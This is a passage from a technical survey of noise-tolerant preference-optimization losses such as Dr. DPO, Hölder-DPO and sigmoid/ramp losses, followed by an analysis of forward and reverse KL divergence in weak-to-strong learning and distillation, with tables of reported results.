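The factor σ(z)^(1/β′) is close to 1 for labels the model finds likely and close to 0 for labels it finds very unlikely. With β′ = 1, the Dr. DPO objective is minus the logarithm of the average σ(z). The sigmoid loss is 1 − σ(z), so the two objectives rank models in the same order on any given set of comparisons. With higher values of β′, Dr. DPO ranks models in the same order as generalized cross-entropy with q = 1/β′. Dr. DPO is therefore closely related to the older noise-tolerant losses.

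Hölder-DPO comes from Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. Minimising log loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the recorded labels and the model's predictions. Hölder-DPO replaces this with the density-power divergence, which statisticians designed to be less sensitive to outliers. If p = σ(z) is the probability the model gives the recorded label, the loss for one comparison is

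−(1 + γ) · p^γ + γ · p^(1+γ)

and its gradient weight is γ(1 + γ) · p^γ · (1 − p)². A higher γ reduces the weight of unlikely labels more sharply. Fujisawa and colleagues use γ = 2 in their main experiments.

At Hölder-DPO's default setting, γ = 2, the weight is 6p²(1 − p)², which is the same for opposite margins, and the losses at z and −z always add up to −1. The loss is therefore symmetric, and the guarantee for uniform flips covers it. This symmetry seems to be a by-product of an approximation. The exact density-power formula sums its second term over both possible labels, and minimising it would recover the frequencies in the recorded labels, as log loss does. Fujisawa and colleagues compute that term from the recorded labels alone, an approximation they describe as coarse. As with other symmetric losses, minimising the resulting loss doesn't show how strong a preference is.

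The table's values are for a batch where 80% of labels have a margin of 4 and 20% have a margin of −4, with equal shares for ROPO's mixture and β′ = 1 for Dr. DPO.

| Loss | Method | Weight at z = 4 | z = 0 | z = −4 | z = −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO | 0.018 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Squared | IPO | −7 | 1 | 9 | 17 |
| Hinge | SLiC | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic and sigmoid | ROPO | 0.018 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
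| Sigmoid | SymPO | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Ramp | SymPO | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Log of the average σ(z) | Dr. DPO | 0.022 | 0.32 | 0.022 | 0.0004 |
| Density power, γ = 2 | Hölder-DPO | 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.002 | 0.0000007 |

Of the smooth losses, Hölder-DPO gives the least weight to disputed labels, so it is also the slowest to correct a model that is confidently wrong. Raising a single margin from −4 to 0 takes about 290 units of training time under Hölder-DPO, compared with 63 under the sigmoid loss.

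Other methods called "distributionally robust" are quite different from Dr. DPO. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) prepares for the worst possible relabelling of each example. With two replies, its loss is (1 − ρ) · ℓ(z) + ρ · ℓ(−|z|), where ρ is the share of the label that may change. If the model disagrees with a label, both terms are the same and the label keeps its full log-loss weight. If the model agrees, the formula is ordinary label smoothing. The method therefore prevents overconfidence, but it does not reduce the weight of a wrong label that the model disagrees with. It is mainly for rankings of several replies, and it helped most in offline tests when errors had badly corrupted the top of the ranking. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses a different problem, that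 a model's users may have different preferences from its annotators, which can happen even if every label is correct.

### Is Hölder-DPO the only redescending loss?

Fujisawa and colleagues state that no earlier alignment method is redescending. Their argument uses influence functions, which measure how far a small share of bad data moves the trained parameters, θ. For a small flip rate ε,

θ(ε) − θ(0) ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · g

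where g is the average gradient of the loss on the flipped comparisons and H is the average curvature of the loss, both measured at the solution for clean labels. The formula divides by the curvature because the same pull moves parameters further where the loss is flat. For a loss that depends on the margin, g includes the gradient weight as a factor. If the weight goes to zero as the model's disagreement grows, and the rest of the gradient stays bounded, so does the influence.

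The proof covers DPO, IPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO. The claim that their weights don't vanish is right for the first four, but differentiating Dr. DPO's objective shows that its weight does vanish for any finite β′. The list also omits the sigmoid loss, whose weight, σ(z)σ(−z), vanishes. So does the weight of an older loss, the forward correction that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Hölder-DPO is therefore one of several redescending losses, and Fujisawa and colleagues' experiments don't compare it with the plain sigmoid loss.

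Influence functions also describe only the effect of a small amount of noise near a solution that clean labels would have produced. They can't show whether training on 40% flipped labels will find such a solution. To cover heavier noise, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that a model with the true preferences would give flipped labels almost no probability. This is reasonable for a misclick on an obvious comparison. But on a close call, even a perfect model gives the wrong label a probability near one half, so a redescending loss would not ignore it.

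### From digit pairs to language models

Nishimori and colleagues first tested symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit is the better one. They trained a small image network on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs and measured how often it scored the larger digit higher in 1,000 new pairs. They averaged the results over five training runs.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
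|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

The ramp loss outperforms log loss by 12.5 points when 40% of the labels are flipped. It also does better by 2.4 points with no added flips, perhaps because the labels already contained mistakes. Nishimori and colleagues drew them from the Bradley–Terry model, which sometimes marks the smaller digit as preferred. If each digit's score was its value, about 9% of the labels were wrong before any were flipped. The unhinged loss is also symmetric, but models trained with it learn so little from clean labels that its tolerance helps only at high flip rates.

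The gaps are much smaller for language models. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one epoch on 20,000 comparisons from either Anthropic's HH data or UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each trained model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. The table gives the win rates. They tested only ROPO's loss, not its other steps.

| Method | HH, no added flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
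|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3% | 80.8% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 56.8% | 54.4% |
| Robust DPO | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 85.1% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

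The sigmoid loss leads DPO by 1.3 points on HH and 3.0 on UltraFeedback with no added flips, and by 2.5 and 5.2 points when 40% of the labels are flipped. So only about half of its advantage at 40% comes from tolerating the added flips better. The rest may come from tolerating mistakes already in the data, or from something unrelated to noise, such as the size of the gradients.

Robust DPO did no better than DPO, even though Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate. The ramp loss, which did best on the digit test, matched DPO on HH with 40% of labels flipped.

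*On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of this work, reports "competitive or higher performance" than existing robust methods at high noise, which is a fair description of the table.

### Why short training narrows the gap

The digit network had ample opportunity to memorise mistaken labels because it was trained on each comparison 100 times. The language models were trained on each comparison only once, so their margins may have stayed too small for the choice of loss to matter much.

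Zhu and colleagues reach a related conclusion for PORT, their method of weighting individual tokens. For uniform flips, their guarantee that weighting reduces the error in the gradient requires

ε > E[σ(−z)]

where z is the margin for the correct label, so the right-hand side is the average probability the model gives to the wrong choice. At the start of training, that probability is ½ for every comparison, and the condition fails for any flip rate below ½. Giving less weight to a pair at that stage removes more good information than bad. With a flip rate of 20%, typical margins have to pass about 1.4 before the guarantee applies.

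The theory in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* supports the same conclusion. The same guarantee for short training covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, and it mainly requires that a smooth loss slope downwards at zero without curving too sharply. The choice of loss matters less than how well the model's internal representation separates the two kinds of example. When separation is poor, the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)².

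The accompanying experiments trained language models to recognise statements expressing particular traits, including a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between agents that can't communicate. Llama-3.1-8B separated the examples of the second trait more clearly. The distance between the average representations was 18.3, compared with 5.1 for the first trait. Accuracy on the second trait also withstood higher flip rates under all three losses. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the examples of both traits better and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both measures. For a short training run, then, a better starting model may help more than a different loss.

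### How well Hölder-DPO performs

Fujisawa and colleagues trained for three epochs, which gives a redescending loss more time to make a difference. They first tested GPT-2 Large on writing positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and they kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They then flipped 10% to 40% of 10,000 training comparisons. Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every flip rate, and its reward kept rising late in training after the other methods had levelled off. At 40% flips, its reward was 0.942 out of a possible 1.

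Fujisawa and colleagues' test follows the design of one in *Provably Robust DPO*. Robust DPO reached 0.99 in the earlier test at the same flip rate, but scored below Hölder-DPO in theirs. Training details can evidently matter as much as the choice between these methods.

The next test used Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's data in which GPT-4 had rewritten the poor preferred replies. Hölder-DPO again did best at every flip rate, with models of both 1.5 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The larger model was the only one whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the rewritten replies more than half the time. The method also identified the flipped labels almost perfectly. However, Golden HH is an unusually favourable case, because if the better reply nearly always reads like GPT-4, a flipped label is easy to spot as an exception to that pattern.

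Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in OASST1, a more varied set of conversations in 35 languages. They trained two larger models on it and again used GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Robust DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Both redescending losses beat DPO, but robust DPO doesn't, which matches Nishimori and colleagues' results. Hölder-DPO leads DPO by about five points, similar to the sigmoid loss's lead on UltraFeedback.

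### Estimating how many labels are wrong

After training, Hölder-DPO can also estimate the share of correct labels:

clean share ≈ p̄ · Σp^γ / Σp^(1+γ)

where p is again the probability the model gives a recorded label, p̄ is its average, and the sums run over the dataset. If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, the formula returns the exact share of correct labels.

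Real models are less certain, and the formula counts their uncertainty as noise. It estimates that no labels are wrong only if the model gives every label the same probability. Suppose all the labels are correct, but the model gives half of them a probability of 0.99 and the other half, which are close calls, a probability of 0.5. With γ = 2, the formula estimates that 16% of the labels are wrong.

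The choice of γ affects the estimate too. In the film-review test with 40% of labels flipped, Fujisawa and colleagues got these results:

| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Share of flagged pairs that were really flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% |

On Anthropic's HH data without added flips, the method estimates that about 25% of labels are wrong. This is within the 15–30% range that annotator agreement suggests, but it is weak support for that range because the same setting gave an estimate of 24% when the true rate was 40%, and close calls alone could produce a substantial estimate. The method is better suited to comparing datasets, and HH had the highest estimate of the three that Fujisawa and colleagues examined.

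The flagged HH pairs also suggest that "flipped" is often the wrong description. Fujisawa and colleagues looked through them and found many harmful requests where both replies supplied the information. If the right response was to refuse, neither reply is good, and reversing the label wouldn't make it correct.

### Removing mistakes or changing the loss

Fujisawa and colleagues clean a dataset by estimating the number of wrong labels and removing that many pairs, starting with those to which the model assigns the lowest likelihood. Cleaning the HH data this way raised the GPT-4 win rate of every method they tried. Plain DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data.

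The two approaches are worth combining. A redescending loss helps find suspicious labels, but it makes the model learn slowly from correct labels that contradict its predictions. Once most of the mistaken labels are removed, log loss lets the model learn from the difficult examples at full strength and recover how strong each preference is. Combining the approaches requires an extra training run and discards some correct labels.

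On the film reviews, the method with γ = 2 flags 24% of pairs and finds only 55% of the flips. Removing the flagged pairs lowers the flip rate from 40% to about 24%. With γ = 6, the method finds 86% of the flips and lowers the rate to about 10%, but it also discards 11% of the correct labels.

Removing pairs permanently is riskier than using the ramp loss, which ignores a pair temporarily and counts it again if its margin rises. *ROPO* tries to reduce this risk by alternating between training with its tolerant loss and filtering out pairs with a high loss. It then uses rejection sampling, which generates new replies and keeps only suitable ones, to recover information from the discarded questions.

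*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared the benefits of selecting preference pairs carefully and using more data. The study ranked pairs by how easily a small change in the model's parameters reduced the margin, then trained on the most stable ones. With 30% of the data, validation accuracy was 62.1% for the stable pairs and 61.0% for a random selection. With 70%, the figures were 74.7% and 72.4%. Choosing better pairs added one or two points, while going from 30% to 70% of the data added more than eleven. A filter that discards a lot of data therefore has to be accurate to be worthwhile.

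### Comparisons from 2026

Cho, Kim and Kim's main method, GAPO, uses the same measure of stability to weight pairs during training. For each batch, it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest, records how much each pair's margin falls, restores the parameters, and gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fell most. This roughly doubles the time each training step takes.

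They tested it on HH data with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and measured how often the model agreed with the labels in the test set.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| GAPO | 66.8% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 59.8% |

Dr. DPO and GAPO are within about a point of each other throughout, and both lead DPO by more with no added flips than with 40% flips. GAPO doesn't distinguish flipped pairs from the rest very well, so most of its lead over DPO probably has another cause. In a separate run with 20% flips, it gave flipped pairs 16.9% less weight than the others on average, which is equivalent to lowering the flip rate from 20% to about 17%.

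A larger test by Cho, Kim and Kim supports this. They compared GAPO with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and adjusts for reply length. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and measured the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. GAPO scored 35.7% and SimPO 32.1% with the original labels, and 27.8% and 25.1% with 20% of labels flipped. GAPO scored higher in both cases, but its score fell slightly more, by 7.9 points compared with 7.0 for SimPO.

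Zhu and colleagues compared a wider range of methods with 30% of labels flipped. They used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of instructions for chatbots, and had a GPT model judge the answers. β-DPO adjusts β from batch to batch, while fDPO and SamS filter or select the training data.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC (hinge) | 55.8% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| IPO (squared) | 57.4% | 46.7% |
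| Conservative DPO | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| fDPO | 60.7% | 48.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 61.6% | 52.5% |
| Robust DPO | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| β-DPO | 63.2% | 50.2% |
| SamS | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| PORT | 67.6% | 53.6% |

The hinge and squared losses again perform about as well as log loss. Dr. DPO gains five or six points over DPO, in line with other redescending losses. Robust DPO gains four or five points here but nothing in Nishimori and colleagues' tests or on OASST1. The effect of its unbiased correction depends heavily on how large the margins become and how long training lasts, which may explain why its results differ.

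PORT's lead over DPO is the largest in the table for LLaMA2, at almost eleven points. Flip rates can't be observed and computing a gradient for each token takes a lot of compute, so PORT instead ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability the model gives them. It lowers a position's weight if the rejected reply's token ranks above the chosen reply's. With Zhu and colleagues' settings, the weights range only from about 1.1 to 2.0. They are centred on 1.5, so they also enlarge the whole margin, much as raising β by half would, and this could explain some of PORT's advantage.

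Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the harmlessness part of the HH data. The win rates were nearly the same as LLaMA2's on AlpacaFarm, and those for DPO (56.8%) and PORT (67.6%) were identical. Such close agreement between different datasets is surprising, so the repeat adds little confidence. PORT's lead over DPO grew from 9.2 points with 20% of labels flipped to 12.5 points with 40% flipped.

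### What injected flips and model judges can show

When researchers flip labels on purpose, they know exactly which labels they changed, and they can show that one loss tolerates additional random mistakes better than another. But the flips come on top of whatever errors the dataset already contains, and a total error rate above 40% is much higher than agreement between annotators suggests for ordinary data. With no added flips, which is closer to normal use, the sigmoid loss led DPO by one to three points in Nishimori and colleagues' tests, and Dr. DPO led by three points in Cho, Kim and Kim's.

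Differences of this size are hard to distinguish from chance. With Nishimori and colleagues' 1,024 test questions, a win rate has a standard error of more than one point. They generated answers with ten random seeds, which measures variation in a trained model's answers but not between training runs. When Cho, Kim and Kim trained SimPO with three different seeds, its length-adjusted win rate ranged from 30.4% to 33.0%. A single run can therefore make a loss look two or three points better than it is. The evidence for redescending losses is stronger than any one of these comparisons, because several groups found an advantage over DPO with different models and datasets.

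The ranking can also depend on how the outputs are judged. In the Mistral-7B test with 20% flips, Dr. DPO beat SimPO by 2.3 points on the length-adjusted win rate but lost by 1.3 points on the unadjusted rate. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied the training labels and GPT-4o-mini judged the results. If the two models share a bias, a policy that learns that bias will score higher.

Random flips are also the kind of error that symmetric losses handle best in theory. When Cho, Kim and Kim made the flips depend on reply length instead, Dr. DPO performed worse than plain DPO once 20% of the labels were wrong.

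## What do mode-seeking and mass-covering objectives do with errors?

The losses compared so far use one recorded label at a time, but some supervisors supply probabilities. A weaker model may assign 60% to reply a and 40% to reply b, or ten annotators may split six to four. Training then has to bring the model's distribution close to the supervisor's, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two depends on their order. One version, reverse KL, gives confident labels more influence relative to hesitant ones. This helps only if the confident labels are usually right, so reverse KL's reputation for ignoring the supervisor's mistakes is mostly undeserved.

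### Forward and reverse KL

Let s_j be the probability the supervisor gives answer j, and p_j the probability the model gives it. Then

forward KL = Σ s_j log(s_j / p_j)

reverse KL = Σ p_j log(p_j / s_j)

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the model's distribution matches the supervisor's and positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over the supervisor's distribution, so it becomes very large if the model almost rules out an answer that the supervisor often gives. A model that can't match the supervisor exactly therefore spreads its probability over all the answers the supervisor might give, which is called mass-covering.

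Reverse KL averages over the model's own distribution. It becomes very large if the model often gives an answer that the supervisor almost rules out, so minimizing it pushes p_j to zero wherever s_j is zero, a property called zero-forcing. Leaving out one of the supervisor's answers increases it much less, so a limited model tends to concentrate on the answers the supervisor supports most, which is called mode-seeking.

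The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Suppose 70% of a supervisor's estimates cluster around 20, which is correct, and 30% cluster around 30, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curve that minimises forward KL has the same mean and variance as all the estimates together. Its standard deviation is 4.7, and its centre is 23, a value the supervisor almost never gives. Reverse KL has two local minima, each a narrow curve over one peak. The curve over 20 has the lower divergence (0.36, compared with 1.20), though training that starts near 30 may stay there.

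In this picture, reverse KL discards the mistakes. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) build on it in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* to recommend reverse KL for learning from a weak supervisor. If a strong image classifier is shown a cat and gives "tiger" a higher probability than "dog", that ranking contains real information about how animals look, so a student should copy the classifier's whole distribution. But a weak supervisor's secondary probabilities may be mostly noise, and Yao, Yang and colleagues expect reverse KL to give them less weight.

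### A flexible model copies the supervisor either way

The picture depends on the bell curve having only one peak. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* that a language model can give the possible next tokens any set of probabilities, so it can match a supervisor with any number of peaks. They prove that the gradient of either divergence is zero only when the model's distribution equals the supervisor's. In their simulations, training with either divergence matched the target within 200 passes, whatever the target's shape.

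With two answers, the proof takes one line. If z is the model's margin for the first answer, p = σ(z), and s is the supervisor's probability for that answer, the gradient weights are

forward KL: s − p

reverse KL: p(1 − p) · [log(s / (1 − s)) − z]

Both are zero only at p = s. A supervisor at (0.6, 0.4) therefore produces a model at (0.6, 0.4) under either divergence:

| Model's probability for the first answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
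|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.714 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.673 |
| 0.8 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.592 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.511 | 0.511 |

Reverse cross-entropy, −Σ p_j log s_j, behaves differently. It is a straight-line function of the model's probabilities, so it is lowest when the model puts everything on the supervisor's top answer, whether the supervisor is at 0.6 or 0.51. As Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, write it out, reverse KL is reverse cross-entropy minus the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its distribution is. The entropy term rewards spreading just enough to bring the model back to the supervisor's own probabilities. Claims about "reverse losses" often cover both, but only reverse cross-entropy sharpens the answers of a flexible model. (For a single recorded label, with the infinite logarithm capped, it is the rescaled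 mean absolute error described earlier.)

All three losses leave the model favoring the first answer, whether or not it is right, so none of them corrects a mistake in this example. If the second answer is right, a model trained with forward or reverse KL still gives the first a 60% probability, and one trained with reverse cross-entropy gives it 100%.

### When one answer has to serve two inputs

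The two divergences lead to different models only if the model can't match the supervisor on every input. Suppose a model can't tell two comparisons apart and must give both the same probability for reply a, while the supervisor gives a 0.99 on one and 0.20 on the other. Setting the sum of the two gradients to zero gives

forward KL: p = (0.99 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.595

reverse KL: z = (4.60 − 1.39) / 2 = 1.60, so p = 0.83

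Forward KL averages the supervisor's probabilities, while reverse KL averages its log-odds. A probability can differ from an even split by at most 0.5, but log-odds have no limit, so a confident label has more influence under reverse KL.

This can change which reply the model prefers. With a third comparison, also labelled 0.20, forward KL gives a probability of 0.46, so the model prefers b. Reverse KL gives 0.65, so the model prefers a, because the one confident label, 0.99, outweighs the two less confident ones. Under reverse KL, four labels of 0.20 are needed to outweigh one of 0.99, and ten to outweigh one of 0.999999. Under forward KL, two are enough in both cases.

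Trusting the confident label makes sense if the supervisor is calibrated, meaning its 99% labels are right 99% of the time. Suppose the two original labels are independent evidence about the same clean label, and neither reply is favoured beforehand. The odds for a are then 99 × 0.25, or about 25 to 1, a probability of 96%. Reverse KL's 0.83 is much closer to that than forward KL's 0.595.

Now suppose that reply a is better in both comparisons but the confident label is wrong, so the supervisor gives reply a probabilities of 0.01 and 0.80. Forward KL produces 0.405 and reverse KL 0.17. Both models assign more probability to the wrong reply, but the reverse KL model assigns it much more. Measured by log loss on the clean label, reverse KL is better by 0.34 when the confident label is right and worse by 0.88 when it is wrong. Its average loss is therefore lower only if the more confident of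 two conflicting labels like these is right at least 72% of the time.

Zero-forcing can block good answers as well as bad ones. When a supervisor gives an answer almost no probability, whether correctly or by mistake, it can keep the model from ever giving that answer, even on other inputs that the model treats alike. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and the weak model's biases. Shared biases are a particular problem because they produce confident errors. For example, if nine of ten annotators prefer the reply with dead links, their agreement makes the wrong choice look clearly right.

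Misclicks and close calls are easier to handle, because reverse KL reduces their influence when a panel's votes reflect its confidence. A lone misclick makes the vote less decisive, and a close call gives a probability near one half, so reverse KL gives both less weight than clear votes.

The terms "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" can also mislead readers about how sure the model will be. Zucchet and Linderman prove that a model trained to a minimum of forward KL has a higher average entropy than its supervisor, by exactly the remaining divergence. In the example with labels of 0.99 and 0.20, the supervisor's average entropy is 0.28 and the remaining divergence is 0.40, so the model's entropy is 0.68. With reverse KL, the model's entropy is 0.45, which is lower but still above the supervisor's. Zucchet and Linderman also compared the two divergences in a small simulated language model,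 where one layer of weights produced the next-token probabilities for many contexts. With few contexts, both divergences matched the supervisor. With more, reverse KL made the model surer than the supervisor, and with too many it made the model less sure.

### One click at a time, and other divergences

Most preference datasets contain one click per comparison, and reverse KL can't use a click directly. The click gives the rejected reply a probability of zero, so reverse KL is infinite unless the model does the same. Replacing the zero with a small number makes the loss finite, but the result then depends on that number. In the earlier group where 74% of recorded labels favour a, the model's probability for a ends up at 0.90 if the replacement is 0.01 and at 0.96 if it is 0.001. Zucchet and Linderman note that forward KL, which is ordinary log loss, is the only option when training on samples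 without the supervisor's probabilities.

Several other divergences do work with single labels. Forward and reverse KL belong to a family called f-divergences, which Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, propose as losses for learning from a weak supervisor. Each has the form

Σ p_j · f(s_j / p_j)

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives forward KL, and f(x) = −log x gives reverse KL. The table shows what some of them become when the supervisor's distribution is a single click and p is the model's probability for the recorded reply. The last column is the probability that minimises the average loss over the group with 74% of labels for a.

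| Divergence | Formula | Loss for one click | Weight at z = 0 | Weight at z = −4 | Best probability for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson χ² | Σ (s_j − p_j)² / p_j | 1/p − 1 | 1 | 54.6 | 0.63 |
| Forward KL | Σ s_j log(s_j / p_j) | −log p | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Jensen–Shannon | average KL from s and from p to their midpoint | between 0 and 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.036 | 0.87 |
| Squared Hellinger | Σ (√s_j − √p_j)² | 2(1 − √p) | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
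| Total variation | ½ Σ \|s_j − p_j\| | 1 − p | 0.25 | 0.018 | 1 |

Three of these are losses from earlier sections under other names. With two replies, Pearson χ² is the exponential loss used in AdaBoost, which gives a label that the model strongly rejects 56 times the weight that log loss gives it. Squared Hellinger is generalized cross-entropy with its parameter set to ½, and total variation is the sigmoid loss. The Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger and total variation losses are redescending.

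The results in the last column differ because training averages the divergence over separate clicks. If the supervisor supplied (0.74, 0.26) as a single distribution, a flexible model would reach 0.74 with the divergence in any row. Forward KL gives the same answer in both cases because the average log loss over the clicks differs from the forward KL to their frequencies only by a constant.

Total variation also combines probabilities differently when a model must give several inputs the same answer. With two possible replies, the model learns the median of the supervisor's labels. For the three comparisons labelled 0.99, 0.20 and 0.20, the median is 0.20, and making the 0.99 label more extreme doesn't change it. Total variation therefore suits a supervisor whose confident mistakes are rare and scattered, while reverse KL is a better fit when the supervisor's confidence is reliable.

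### When training stops early

Training usually ends before the model reaches the minimum, so how fast it learns each label also matters. Suppose the supervisor gives a reply a probability of 0.99. The table shows the size of the gradient from that label on a single margin under each divergence, using the gradient weights above.

| Model's margin for the reply | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
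| 0 | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| −4 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| −8 | 0.99 | 0.004 |

Reverse KL is therefore redescending as well. If the model is already confident and correct, a confident mistake by the supervisor changes it slowly, and a short training run may end before much damage is done. This is a form of tolerance, but it comes from incomplete training and would disappear if training continued. It also slows the supervisor's confident corrections when the model is confident and wrong.

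The effect reverses when the model is undecided. At a margin of zero, the label pulls more than twice as hard under reverse KL as under forward KL. A new reward model starts with margins near zero, so under reverse KL it initially learns the supervisor's confident labels faster, including the wrong ones.

### When the model supplies its own examples

There are too many possible written answers to sum over, so training estimates the divergence from samples. Forward KL requires answers sampled from the supervisor, while reverse KL requires answers sampled from the model and the probability the supervisor assigns to each one. Training a model on its own answers in this way is called on-policy distillation, where distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model.

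*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the student writes an answer, and each token earns a reward equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. The student receives rewards only for tokens it writes, so it can't pick up a bad habit of the teacher's that it never shows, or learn a good answer that it never produces. As with the wrong reference answers in reinforcement learning described earlier, the student's existing behaviour determines which of the teacher's errors it can learn.

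Zucchet and Linderman found that the choice of divergence affected a student model's entropy two to three times as much as whether the student or the teacher wrote the training answers. They distilled larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters on maths problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whoever wrote the answers. Sampling from the student raised entropy slightly, although this sampling is often blamed for the lower variety of on-policy students. The two choices can be made separately, token by token, so a student can train on its own answers without using reverse KL.

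Reverse KL can remove valid variety along with errors. Jin and colleagues examined a 1.7-billion-parameter student after on-policy distillation with reverse KL from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. On competition maths problems, the teacher was highly uncertain at 18.5% of its tokens, compared with 6.8% for the student. They argue that many such points offer several valid next steps. In a simulation with 80 possible answers, an uncertain teacher also gave a less stable training signal. The student's most probable answer changed 84 times during training, compared with about 7 times when the teacher was confident.

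Their remedy adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds a threshold. On six maths benchmarks, this increased the share of problems the student solved at least once in eight attempts, compared with ordinary on-policy distillation. The gains ranged from 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points and were largest for the largest student. The teacher's lower-ranked answers were apparently worth keeping in this case. Minority answers may also be worth keeping when annotators disagree over taste, but neither divergence can distinguish that kind of disagreement from one caused by mistakes.

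### The dispute over distillation

Most evidence on forward and reverse KL comes from ordinary distillation, where a small student model is trained to match a larger teacher. Wu and colleagues concluded that the mode-seeking and mean-seeking labels don't apply to language models. On their account, the two divergences share a goal and differ only in which tokens they fit first. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it starts with the common tokens. Reverse KL penalises a token most when the student gives it a high probability and the teacher gives it a low one, so it starts with the rare tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore combined the two, giving more weight to whichever was currently needed.

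Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, reply that the two divergences share an optimum only if the student has enough capacity and training reaches the exact minimum, which rarely happens. They fitted simulated distributions with 1,000 and 50,000 possible tokens. After 300 passes, the two divergences gave similar solutions for the smaller vocabulary, but reverse KL gave a much better fit for the larger one. They attribute this to the factor p_j in the gradient of reverse KL. Once the student gives a token almost no probability, that token nearly drops out of training, which leaves fewer to fit.

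Both groups trained student models on about 14,000 instructions and scored the models' answers with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. For each group, the table shows the average score across the benchmarks in its main results, three for Wu and colleagues and five for Luong and colleagues.

| Study | Teacher and student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
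|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2, 1.5 billion to 120 million parameters | 19.79 | 19.95 |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA 6.7 billion to TinyLLaMA 1.1 billion | 25.75 | 26.91 |
| Luong and colleagues | Qwen3, 32 billion to 4 billion | 25.65 | 27.30 |
| Luong and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion to 1 billion | 22.90 | 26.71 |
| Luong and colleagues | OPT, 6.7 billion to 1.3 billion | 20.91 | 21.07 |

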